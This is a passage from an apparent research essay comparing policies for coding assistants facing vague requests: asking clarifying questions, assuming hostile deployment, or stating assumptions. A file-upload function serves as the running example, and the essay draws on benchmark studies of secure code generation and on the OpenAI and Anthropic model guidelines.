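Agents also adjusted to what they were told about the user. When the instructions said that the user was waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress score rose by 25.6 points. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions, which suggests that it was partly able to select the more useful ones.

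Another option is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that divided the work this way solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete code-repair tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

More recent models still have trouble even when they can ask freely. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client for as long as they wanted, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60. Across nine models, those that could explain the client's requirements better also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. More capable models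 are likely to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that asking questions led to better software.

### When in a task an answer still helps

An assistant might start work and ask only when it gets stuck. To test how this delay affects success, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work on 84 of the LHAW variants, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

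| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

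In the tool tasks, information about the goal was nearly worthless by the halfway point. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In code repair, however, even an answer near the end was better than none for all three kinds of information in the table. Each code-repair row covers only 21 to 31 pairings of a model and a task, so small differences between columns mean little. Still, code repair seems fairly tolerant of late answers, probably because an agent can go back and edit the code.

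Left to themselves, the agents asked late, if at all. In 100 sessions each of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Human clients and freelancers clarified requirements earlier. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation.

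For the upload function, the best time to ask depends on what the answer would change. An assistant can add a size limit at the end, but moving the files to another host and checking permissions on every link affects the design, so it is better to ask about that at the start. In the experiments, an agent that lacks information may see a test fail and realize that something is wrong. But the upload function saves the file and returns the link in all three deployments, so a wrong assumption about who can reach it may never produce an error that would prompt the assistant to ask.

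### Would asking make the code more secure?

None of this research measures whether asking makes code safer. The ten types of ambiguity in ClarifyCodeBench include units, rounding and output format, but not who will use the program or how sensitive its data is. Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information developers need before they start, and arrived at six categories, none of which is security. Security might come up under "technical context" or "business semantics", but the scores wouldn't show whether it did.

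Suppose an agent in one of these benchmarks asks who will be able to reach the software.

| Benchmark | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| ClarifyCodeBench | The stock reply denies any ambiguity, and the score falls |
| ClarEval | It earns no credit unless it matches a listed point |
| LHAW | The simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgment, unless the question concerns the removed text |
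| SWE-Clar | The simulated client answers from the full requirements, but the tasks no longer involve external deployment |

The scoring makes some sense for what these benchmarks measure, since a sorting exercise has no attackers to ask about. But the scores don't measure how good an agent's questions are in general. Functional tests check whether the upload function saves a file and returns a link. They pass whether or not a stranger can read the salary list, so a question that would have protected the list earns nothing. On a ClarifyCodeBench task with one missing detail, an agent that asked about exposure before asking the expected question would score 0.63 instead of 1. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to ask better questions about software tasks. Whether such training encourages security questions depends on what earns the reward.

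CONTRA's filter would probably discard the exposure question as well. If the two answers are "only me" and "anyone who signs up", neither describes a behavior of the program, so the question might fail the relevance check. If it passed, the filter would run the six programs on inputs that are valid under both answers, such as a holiday photo, and all six would save it. Safe and unsafe versions differ on names like `../notes.txt` and `page.php`, but the filter would leave these out because the public version should reject them as invalid. If the programs used random file names, a sensible precaution, no two would return the same link, and the filter would also have no stable output to compare. Fang and colleagues caution that failing this check doesn't prove two versions equivalent. Adding hostile inputs to the test would be an obvious fix.

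No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the security of code written after an assistant asked security questions. Darji and Lutellier report a single anecdote that comes close. Their assistant asked what should happen if a request to another service failed, then wrote code that handled the failure, although the user never answered. They call the question security-related, which overstates its connection to security, and they leave the effect on security to further study. *HiLDe* (2025) is a related but different experiment that uses security tasks to examine how the design of an interactive assistant affects programmers' awareness and control.

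There is better evidence that the right information would help if the assistant had it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that coding agents wrote more secure code on two benchmarks when they received the applicable security requirements along with the task. Bappy and colleagues noticed something similar among their engineers, who got more secure code when they revised their prompts with security in mind, though the group was too small to show by how much. But a requirement such as "check permission on every download" is already an instruction, whereas the assistant would still have to work out what follows from a user's answer such as "it's for our intranet."

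So the security case for asking first rests mostly on reasoning. The reasoning is fairly strong for the upload function, because the answer changes most of the design and the user is unlikely to notice a wrong guess. It is weak for anything the assistant can make safe at no cost, such as generating the file names itself. The question should also cover one thing at a time. Pu and colleagues found that poor wording was the most common fault in agents' questions, chiefly because agents packed several questions into one. Under this policy, the assistant would ask about access before writing any code, and leave the salary list for a follow-up if the answer made it relevant:

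> Who will be able to upload files or open the links: only you on your own computer, people with a company login, or anyone on the internet? For your own use, a short script is enough. For the other two, I'd add permission checks and store the files where the web server can't run them. If you don't know yet, could you tell me the widest group you expect?

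## The case for assuming hostile conditions

An assistant that follows this policy writes the upload function for the public site unless the user tells it otherwise. The same reasoning underlies *fail-safe defaults*, one of eight computer security principles in a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Under this principle, software refuses access unless there is a specific reason to grant it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and staff may open only in an emergency.

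The argument for denying access by default is that people discover mistakes sooner. Suppose the employee tool keeps a list of who may open each file, and someone forgets to put the head of personnel on the list for the salary file. She gets an error, complains, and has access by lunchtime. Now suppose the tool instead lets everyone open every file except those on a list of secret files. If someone forgets to add the salary file to that list, the mistake doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so it can last until somebody takes advantage of it.

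If a coding assistant wrongly assumes hostile conditions and writes an upload function that refuses users' spreadsheets, they will soon notice. If it wrongly assumes safe conditions and writes one that lets strangers read the salary list, they may never notice. This argument for assuming hostile conditions is weaker when the person refused has no one to complain to. For example, a job applicant whose CV is rejected by the careers form may apply elsewhere, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

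Code also tends to end up in settings it wasn't written for. Someone writes a script for their own laptop, a colleague asks for a copy, and a year later it runs on a server. Nobody tells the assistant about the change, but if the code was strict from the start, it is more likely to be safe on the server.

Some users don't know to ask for security. Professional engineers rarely mention it in their prompts, and many people who now build software with AI aren't engineers. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul (2026) warns that AI agents take the easiest route and often recommend insecure configurations to these builders. Koul wants the builders to have templates that are secure by default.

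Governments have made much the same case to software companies. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in 2023 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including agencies from twelve other countries, calls a product secure by default if it resists the most common threats without extra steps by the customer. Many companies ship a "hardening guide" that explains how to lock a product down, but many customers never learn that it exists, and attackers can read it to find weaknesses in products that haven't been locked down. CISA would replace it with a "loosening guide" that explains which protections a customer might relax and the risks of doing so. It also wants manufacturers to remove insecure features even if this breaks existing setups, though it concedes that such changes can disrupt customers' operations and that customers' views matter.

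In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the idea to coding assistants. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, wrote that "AI models must generate safe, hardened code out of the box", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Head Urges Industry to Develop Vibe Coding Safeguards*. Extending the idea from products to assistants is a large step, because a manufacturer knows what its product is for, and CISA expects it to tailor a threat model to it, while an assistant may be writing a single function whose purpose it has to guess.

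### A reasonable worst case

"Hostile conditions" can't mean every imaginable attack. CISA's definition covers only prevalent threats. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* assesses each of Britain's national risks by its reasonable worst case, the worst form it could plausibly take. The CVSS rule treats vulnerabilities in much the same way.

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, explains that without a standard of reasonableness, people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, which leaves out half of the cost-benefit comparison. Schneier was writing about terrorism, but a programmer can make the same mistake.

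For the upload request, the public site with open sign-up is a reasonable worst case. A function that returns a link is probably part of a web application, and many web applications let strangers register. An attacker might already administer the server, but no check inside the function would stop them. For a script that renames holiday photos, the worst plausible outcome is lost pictures, so the assistant should guard against overwriting files. Even this policy therefore requires some judgment about context, and it only determines what the assistant does when the available evidence leaves the threat model unclear.

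### What models write when the request is vague

The policy needs defending because older models did not protect their code by default. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools from the time of Claude 3 and GPT-4o on Python requests that mostly did not mention security, and all seven produced vulnerable code.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,700 prompts in nine languages. Half of the prompts carried one of three risks:

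- The requirements were ambiguous, as in a request for a login service that doesn't mention password protection.
- The operating context was missing. One example is a file upload service that might be public, internal or limited to trusted users.
- The request conflicted with security, for instance by asking for code that skips certificate checks.

The researchers paired each risky prompt with a version that described the same task but added security guidance. They ran every prompt five times. Reviewers, with help from code scanners and GPT-5, then labeled each output as vulnerable or secure.

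Every model's vulnerability rate on the risky prompts was above 56%. The rate was 66% for prompts with ambiguous requirements and 52% for those where security and function conflicted. The added guidance lowered the rate for every model, with reductions ranging from 37% for the small Qwen3-4B to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The one risky prompt that the study prints in full, a request for user management in an online shop's internal system, opens by telling the model to ensure that the code is secure. The paired prompt repeats this instruction and adds a list of specific risks, such as command injection. If the other pairs follow the same pattern, the experiment compared a general request for security with a detailed one, and the 66% is not the rate for users who never mention security. That would reflect worse on the models, because they wrote vulnerable code after being asked for secure code.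 It would also fit Koul's argument that telling an AI to "be secure" isn't enough. An assistant that assumes hostile conditions would have to work out which attacks matter for the task.

The researchers deliberately left facts such as who can reach an upload service out of the prompts, so the reviewers must have assumed some deployment to give a yes-or-no label. The researchers also wrote some prompts around known types of weakness, so the rates don't show how often ordinary requests lead to vulnerable code.

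In the conflict scenario, up to 19% of outputs were secure without the guidance and vulnerable with it, and the share of secure outputs rose by only 12 percentage points overall. Chance could account for these reversals. The models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers differ, so some outputs would have gone from secure to vulnerable even if the same prompt had been run twice. If the 12 points are an average over the same outputs as the 52% that were vulnerable without the guidance, about 40% were still vulnerable with it. Pairing the two sets of outputs at random would then produce the same 19% (0.48 × 0.40). Ma and colleagues did not test whether the code still worked, so their study can't show whether the added security made the code less functional.

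### One security standard for every task

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Pedro Farinha, October 2026) tests the policy more directly. Farinha gave a coding agent security requirements for each task before it wrote any code. A server chose the requirements by matching words in the task to a catalogue. The catalogue has three risk levels, which an organization would normally assign based on an application's exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of a failure. The benchmark tasks didn't include this information, so Farinha used the middle level for all of them.

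In the first experiment, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 59 short Python programs from a benchmark called DualGauge.

| Programs that passed | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| All functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| All tests of both kinds | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

The security gain is large. Twenty-three programs went from failing to passing all their security tests, and three went from passing to failing. Passes rose from 16 to 30 on the 34 path traversal tests, and from zero to nine on the nine tests for log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log.

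Farinha chose the last row in advance as the main measure, and its result is inconclusive. Eight programs improved and two got worse. If the requirements had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in nine (p = 0.109). The result also depends on a repair to the benchmark's software, which had stopped 22 of the programs written with requirements from starting. Before the repair, the score was 11 with requirements and 12 without.

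The second experiment used BaxBench, a benchmark of 28 web applications that runs real attacks against the finished code. With Claude Opus 4.5, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. When Claude Code wrote the applications using Opus 4.7, this number fell slightly, from 16 to 15 with one web framework and from 18 to 16 with another.

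BaxBench also has a prompt that lists the weaknesses its tests check for, though no real assistant would have that list. With this prompt, Opus 4.5 produced 27 working applications out of 28, and 23 were also secure, five more than with the general requirements. In the Claude Code runs, the prompt did better than the requirements with one framework and slightly worse with the other. With so few applications, this is only a hint that knowing the relevant threats protects code while breaking less of it than applying a whole standard does.

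There are good reasons to be cautious about all these numbers. Farinha designed the security manual, the catalogue and the server under test. He fixed the catalogue before he ran the benchmarks and has published the results for others to check, but he revised the agent's instructions during a day of trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. Each model wrote only one program per task and condition. GPT-4o judged most of the DualGauge results, and it marked two programs that had not run properly as passing every security test. These problems leave the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't seem enough to explain away a gain of 23 programs against three.

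### Code that is too strict

With Opus 4.5, the requirements led to failures in six BaxBench applications that had worked without them. Two had ordinary bugs. The other four were stricter than the task required:

- One refused to start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that had no Content-Type header.
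- One rejected a request that contained an unexpected field.

A sensible-looking rule caused trouble in the login application. The specification gave the login request two fields, an email address and a password, and the model followed a requirement to reject unknown fields. The benchmark's functional test registered a user and then logged in by sending the same data again, including the user's name. The application returned error 401, which normally means a failed login, so a developer would probably have started by looking for a wrong password. One of the three security tests logged in the same way and also couldn't get past the login, so the benchmark couldn't assess the application's security. The version written without requirements ignored the extra field, passed the functional test and resisted every attack.

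Farinha replies that some of the tests were unreasonable. He argues that an application should reject a password like `pass1`, and published standards call for passwords of at least eight characters and longer secret keys. He reran the code from the Claude Code runs with passwords, keys and card numbers that met such standards. On one framework, 20 applications written with requirements were then both working and secure, against 17 written without them. On the other, there were 19 of each. Before the change, on the same updated version of the benchmark, the counts were 16 against 17 and 17 against 19. The differences remain small, and he chose the new values after seeing the results.

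His reply is convincing for passwords and keys but doesn't cover everything. In DualGauge, 17 of the 23 programs that gained full security failed at least one functional test, and Farinha attributes seven of these failures to a requirement that the test wasn't written to handle. He could cite a standard that contradicts the test for only one of the seven. He calls the other six practices defensible but says they have no agreed threshold.

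A user who adds code to an existing project faces constraints much like a benchmark's. For example, a colleague's program may already send an extra field that the new code rejects, and that program will stop working even if the rule against extra fields is reasonable.

Other experiments have produced over-strict code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a task that stores values in the header of a web response. An attacker can insert extra headers by adding a line break to such a value. When the prompt described possible weaknesses, the code blocked line breaks, but it also allowed only one language in the language header. Browsers routinely send several, such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`, and four of the five versions failed for this reason. In a directory listing task, one version refused every absolute path, although the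 task didn't rule them out.

The same trade-off appeared with a newer model. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote 48 programs five times each. When the prompt asked it only to check that the code worked, 94.2% of the programs passed the functional tests and 87.1% passed the security tests. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the security pass rate rose to 91.2% and the functional pass rate fell to 88.8%. The share that passed both rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

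Al Mamun and Uddin avoided most of this loss with a system called SecGent. It selects the five most relevant entries from a catalogue of 944 weaknesses and writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. If the code fails, the model can repair it, but SecGent keeps a repair only if the code now passes a test it had failed and still passes those it had passed. For the header task, most of its programs rejected line breaks and left everything else alone. With Sonnet 5.5, 93.3% of its programs passed the functional tests and 93.8% passed the security tests.

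Across five models, repairs made 71 programs both working and secure, and 66 of these had not worked before. Functional tests are therefore a useful check on an assistant that assumes attackers, since many of its mistakes will be refusals. The tests have to be good, though, because in two cases a repair rejected every header value containing a space, and SecGent's own test missed this because it used only `en-US`.

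All three benchmarks include security tests for their tasks. The benchmarks can show that a protection breaks something the functional tests cover, but not how often the protection would have been pointless, as it would have been on the laptop.

### Which protections are nearly free

Some protections change how a program does its work without changing what a legitimate user can do. CISA recommends two for web applications. A parameterized query sends the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run that text as part of the command. Automatic escaping makes a browser display text from users instead of running it as code. SecGent's directory listing passed the path to the operating system as a plain argument, which prevented command injection and still accepted every valid directory.

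Safe code is often no longer than unsafe code. Morkonda and colleagues asked for code that opens an image whose name comes from a web address. Google's Gemini produced code that opened any file the visitor named, including the server's password file. IBM's watsonx used a library function that can't leave the image folder. An assistant can choose the safe function every time without knowing anything about the deployment.

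Limits and refusals change what the program does. One DualGauge task asked for a function to compute Fibonacci numbers. When given the requirements, the agent capped the input at 100,000, and anything larger produced "Invalid input." The cap makes sense on a public server, because the version without it ran for a minute on an enormous number until the test harness stopped it. But a student who wants the 150,000th Fibonacci number gets an error that doesn't mention the limit.

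When given the requirements, Opus 4.5 limited field lengths in 25 of the 28 BaxBench applications, limited request rates or resource use in 16, and in 21 switched off the page that documents the application's interface. None of the applications written from the plain prompt did any of these things. A developer might welcome all of these measures before a public launch but still be puzzled by the missing documentation on the first day.

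For the upload function, the costs look roughly like this.

| Protection | What a legitimate user notices |
|---|---|
| File names that the program generates | Nothing on a web site; on a laptop, files that are hard to find by name |
| Storage outside the published folders | Nothing, as long as the download page works |
| Login and permission check | An extra step, and links that other people can't open |
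| List of allowed file types | Refusal of any type that isn't on the list |
| Size limit | Refusal of large files |

The case for assuming hostile conditions is strongest for the first two rows, which an assistant could include in almost any web application. The other three are right for the public site, but each will get in some user's way elsewhere. The assistant can reduce the harm by putting every limit where the user can find it and by writing error messages that state the rule, which the Fibonacci function failed to do. Under this policy, the main part of its answer to the upload request might be:

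```python
import secrets
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/srv/private_uploads")  # not a published folder
TYPES = {".jpg", ".pdf", ".png"}
LIMIT = 10_000_000                     # bytes

def save_upload(user, name, data):
    if not user.can_upload:
        raise PermissionError("This account can't upload files.")
    ending = Path(name).suffix.lower()
    if ending not in TYPES:
        raise ValueError("Only JPG, PDF and PNG files are allowed.")
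    if len(data) > LIMIT:
        raise ValueError("Files can be at most 10 MB.")
    file_id = secrets.token_hex(16) + ending
    (FOLDER / file_id).write_bytes(data)
    record_owner(file_id, user)        # for the check on download
    return "/files/" + file_id
```

On the laptop, this fails at the first attempt, because a personal script has no accounts and nothing to pass as `user`. The owner finds out at once, and a short loosening guide below the code can explain what to remove:

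> This version is for a public site where anyone can open an account. The download page should let only a file's owner open it. The size limit should also be set in your web server, or the server will read the whole file before this check runs. A public site also needs a malware scan, protection against forged requests and a way to report illegal content. You can accept other files by adding their endings to `TYPES`, but HTML and SVG should stay out because they can run scripts in a visitor's browser. If only you will use this on your own computer, you can remove the account, type and size checks, but they should go back in before anyone else can reach it.

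## The case for going ahead and stating the assumptions

Under the third policy, the assistant makes its best guess about the deployment, writes code to suit it and adds an *assumption note*, a short statement in the reply or the code of what it assumed about the deployment context. The user gets working code at once and can correct the guess if it was wrong. An assistant that asks first makes the user wait, and one that assumes hostile conditions gives the laptop owner a function that fails on its first run.

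A specific statement may also be easier to respond to than an open question. A developer who can't describe the threat model of an upload tool can probably still confirm or deny "I assumed only your colleagues can open these links." Users need to reply only if the assumption is wrong. If the assistant guesses right four times out of five, one user in five has to reply, whereas all five would have to answer a clarifying question.

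The policy suits agents that work unattended. An agent that guesses at midnight instead of stopping to ask a question will have produced something to review by morning. Late corrections are often easy, too. Gulati and colleagues found that late answers do fairly little harm in code repair, and an assistant can rewrite a short function in seconds. Corrections get harder once other work depends on the guess, for example when the company has hundreds of uploaded files and no record of who owns them.

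All this depends on the assistant noticing that it has made an assumption, and on somebody reading the note.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing fact itself, such as by searching files, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. Instead of asking a trivial question, it may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. The model should normally attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. Where feasible, it should start work and ask its questions at the same time.

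The examples in that version show when OpenAI wants the model to make an assumption and when it wants the model to ask. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean or use what it remembers about the user. In a coding example, a developer wants a short Python function translated into JavaScript and wants only valid JavaScript back. The approved answer begins with a comment that the code is for Node.js, and OpenAI marks asking about the runtime environment as a violation.

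That comment is a very short assumption note, but it is long enough because the code stops with an error on its first line if the developer runs it in a browser instead. A wrong assumption about who can reach the upload function causes no error, so the note about it needs more detail. OpenAI's general rule doesn't settle the upload request either, because the assistant doesn't know what the files are. A wrong guess would do little harm if they are holiday photos and a great deal if one of them is the salary list.

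The same version also tells the model to volunteer anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, including possible side effects of its advice. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A link that strangers can open seems like something a user should hear about. If there is a lot to disclose, the model should give the key points first and the details on request.

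OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on October 29 organized the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

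Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. By this account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. No single upload function can cover every possibility, because the permission check that a public site needs would break the laptop script. The new text also encourages the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, while leaving the decision to the user. An assumption note that strangers could open the links does much the same.

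*Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules the company might have written. For underspecified requests, this presumably means Claude should ask about missing details for a payment system but guess them for a script that renames photos. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment where instructions run out, but Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown.

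Neither company's document is evidence of what its models do. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

### What a useful note contains

Many replies with code end in a sentence like this one:

> Remember to consider security before using this code in production.

This is true of almost any program and gives the reader nothing to check. A useful note states a condition, what happens if it is false, and what to change in that case.

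| Part of the note | Example for the upload function | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Only people with the company login can open `/files/` | Log out and try a link |
| Consequence if it is false | Anyone who gets hold of a link can read the file | Decide whether that matters for these files |
| Change to make then | Put `/files/` behind the login | Make the change or ask the assistant to make it |

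The condition has to be something the reader can check. "The environment is trusted" isn't, because two people could look at the same server and disagree. The consequence is easy to leave out, and participants in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study usually did, but a busy developer needs it to tell whether the condition is worth checking.

The upload function rests on dozens of assumptions, including that the disk has space and that Python is installed. A note listing them all would hide the important ones. An assumption belongs in the note if it could plausibly be false and the user wouldn't find out from an error message. The note can leave out disk space, because a full disk causes an error message, but it should include the assumption about the login, which could be false without causing one.

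The assistant should probably state the assumption in a one- or two-line comment above the function and explain it more fully in the reply. A colleague who copies the script a year later will get the comment but not the chat. The comment should be short because comments can go out of date when somebody changes the code without updating them.

### Finding the assumptions in the code

An assistant can only state the assumptions it has noticed. Liu and Böhme developed a method for noticing them in CREED, their tool for inferring developers' assumptions. CREED uses a single prompt that takes a language model through one function in five steps:

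1. The model identifies what the function does, both in its individual operations and as a whole.
2. For each action, it infers what the developer must have believed.
3. It judges whether each belief is reasonable by the standards of normal security practice.
4. It works out the conditions under which each belief would turn out to be false.
5. It reports each possible flaw with its cause and the conditions under which an attacker could exploit it.

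For the original four-line upload function, the method might identify the assumption that `name` is a plain file name. If somebody else supplies `../notes.txt`, that assumption is false and the function writes outside its folder. To complete the assumption note, the assistant only needs to add the change to make.

In Liu and Böhme's test, CREED used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and explained 39 of 50 vulnerabilities dating from September 2025 to March 2026. The same model explained 34 with extended thinking and a more conventional prompt to search like a security expert. Without its fourth step, working out the conditions, CREED explained 33, so that step seems to help the model find flaws as well as describe them.

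CREED reported 310 findings, or 7.9 for each known vulnerability it explained, compared with 11.3 for the conventional prompt. Many of the findings that did not explain a known vulnerability were also correct. The researchers checked the first finding for every function by hand and judged 37 of the 50 to be real flaws, including 14 they had not been looking for.

Ten of the 13 false alarms show an advantage of stating conditions. In these, CREED had derived the condition correctly, but code elsewhere in the program already prevented it. Stating the condition was accurate, whereas simply calling the function vulnerable would have been wrong. A reader who knew the surrounding code could dismiss the alarm, though doing so would still take time.

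Six findings per function are far too many for a reply to a user. The researchers had three other agents debate the findings and discard the weak ones. This cut the load to 2.8 findings for each known vulnerability, but the system then explained only 18 of the 50. Reading only the first two findings for each function gave about the same load, 2.9, and covered 34. An assistant with room for only a couple of assumptions may therefore do better to state the first ones it thinks of than to debate which ones to discard.

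Some vulnerabilities depended on rules that were not in the code. In one application, a user who isn't allowed to download a file shouldn't be able to share it either, but CREED could not infer this rule from the code. Liu and Böhme conclude that further improvement depends on giving the tool the application's security policy and trust model. An assistant writing the upload function likewise lacks the rules that apply to the salary list.

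The experiment also used code from existing projects. A model that reviews a function it has just written may make the same assumption twice.

### How often assistants volunteer a warning

Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, measured how often models point out a security problem that nobody asked about. They took 300 Stack Overflow questions that didn't mention security but contained code a scanner had flagged as vulnerable. For half of the questions, somebody had raised a security concern in an answer or comment. For the other half nobody had, and the researchers altered that code, for example by renaming variables, so that the models were less likely to recognize it from their training.

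| Model | Warnings where people had raised security (150 questions) | Warnings where nobody had (150 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 (40%) | 25 (17%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 (28%) | 19 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 (22%) | 18 (12%) |

One user asked why a stray character appeared at the end of each web address in a file. All three models fixed the problem, but none mentioned that the user's code also switched off certificate checks, which lets an attacker intercept the traffic. Path traversal, the flaw in the four-line upload function, came up in only a few questions, and the models caught it once at most.

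The drop between the columns may mean that the models were partly repeating warnings they had seen in training. The second set may also contain flaws that are harder to see, or a few false alarms from the scanner that no human had checked. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at finding vulnerabilities. But a model that can find a flaw won't necessarily mention it, and Fang and colleagues' count of Claude Code's closing messages suggests that even Opus 5 seldom gave users a full account of the choices it had made for them.

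When the older models did give a warning, it was usually informative. On the first set of questions, more than 90% of each model's warnings explained the cause of the problem, compared with 82% of warnings by people on Stack Overflow. The models explained less often how an attacker could exploit the flaw, which a reader needs to know to judge how important it is.

The researchers chose 50 questions, 25 from each set, for which no model had given a warning. When they added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the prompt, GPT-4 warned about the flaw in 19 questions from the first set and 6 from the second. When they gave it the scanner's findings instead, it addressed 24 and 20, so many of the missing warnings on the second set were due to GPT-4 not detecting the flaw. The extra emphasis also led GPT-4 to ignore the user's question in four of the 50 replies and deal only with the security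 problem.

### If nobody reads the note

The main objection to this policy is that a note doesn't protect anything by itself. If the user copies the code and skips the note, strangers can still read the salary list, and the users who skip the note may well be the ones who most need it. A clarifying question at least holds up the work until somebody answers, and code written for hostile conditions keeps its safeguards whether or not anyone reads the explanation.

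Real conversations give this objection some support. Sajadi and colleagues searched 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly by October 2023 and found 102 technical ones that discussed security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them. Users asked more about it in 14 of those, continued without following up on it in 49, and wrote nothing more in six.

Only one user in five responded, but most of the remarks were poor. Only 24 of the 69 contained any details about implementation. Many of the rest resembled the generic warning above, including one that merely told the user to keep privacy and security in mind, which left little to ask about. In one of the better conversations, ChatGPT explained that prepared statements prevent SQL injection, and the user asked it to rewrite the code with them. The study doesn't show whether detailed remarks drew more replies in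 general. Users who didn't reply didn't necessarily ignore the advice, since some may have fixed the code themselves or correctly decided that the remark didn't apply.

One in five is also far above the rate in the WildChat conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied, where users hardly ever followed up on security. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled different users and counted different things, but it fits the idea that people ask about security more often after someone has brought it up.

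Programmers can be much more responsive to advice that is specific and appears while they work. Peter Leo Gorski, Luigi Lo Iacono and colleagues tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), an online experiment with 53 participants. They modified a Python cryptography library to display a warning when a participant's code used it insecurely, for example by choosing a weak encryption algorithm. Where possible, the warning included code to fix the problem. Of the participants who received the advice, 73% fixed their insecure code.

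An assumption note can copy some of this, because it can be specific and include the fix. But the library warned programmers only after they had done something insecure, while an assistant usually doesn't know whether its assumption is false. If nine in ten notes don't apply, people will learn to skip the one that does, and participants in a short experiment had little time to get used to warnings. They were also writing the code themselves, whereas someone who has handed the whole task to an agent may never look at the file. Even under these favorable conditions, more than a quarter of those who saw the advice left the problem in place.

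So the objection is right about assumptions whose failure would be both serious and silent. For some of these, the assistant can have the code enforce the assumption. If it writes a small web server assuming that only the user will open it, it can set the server to accept connections only from the same computer. This doesn't inconvenience the laptop owner, and it keeps out everyone else on the café Wi-Fi. Anyone who wants to share the server has to change that line, and a comment beside it can explain what else to add. This approach doesn't work for conditions the code can't control or test, such as whether a spreadsheet is confidential.

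### The reply to the upload request

The words "uploaded" and "link" suggest a web application, and the assistant might guess that it is an internal one. It should still include the protections that cost almost nothing, because a fix that takes one line is better than a note about the missing fix. Its answer might be:

```python
import secrets
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path.home() / "private_uploads"  # must not be a published folder

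# Assumes that only logged-in colleagues can upload or open /files/,
# and that any of them may read any file. If not, add permission checks.
def save_upload(name, data):
    FOLDER.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
    file_id = secrets.token_hex(16) + Path(name).suffix
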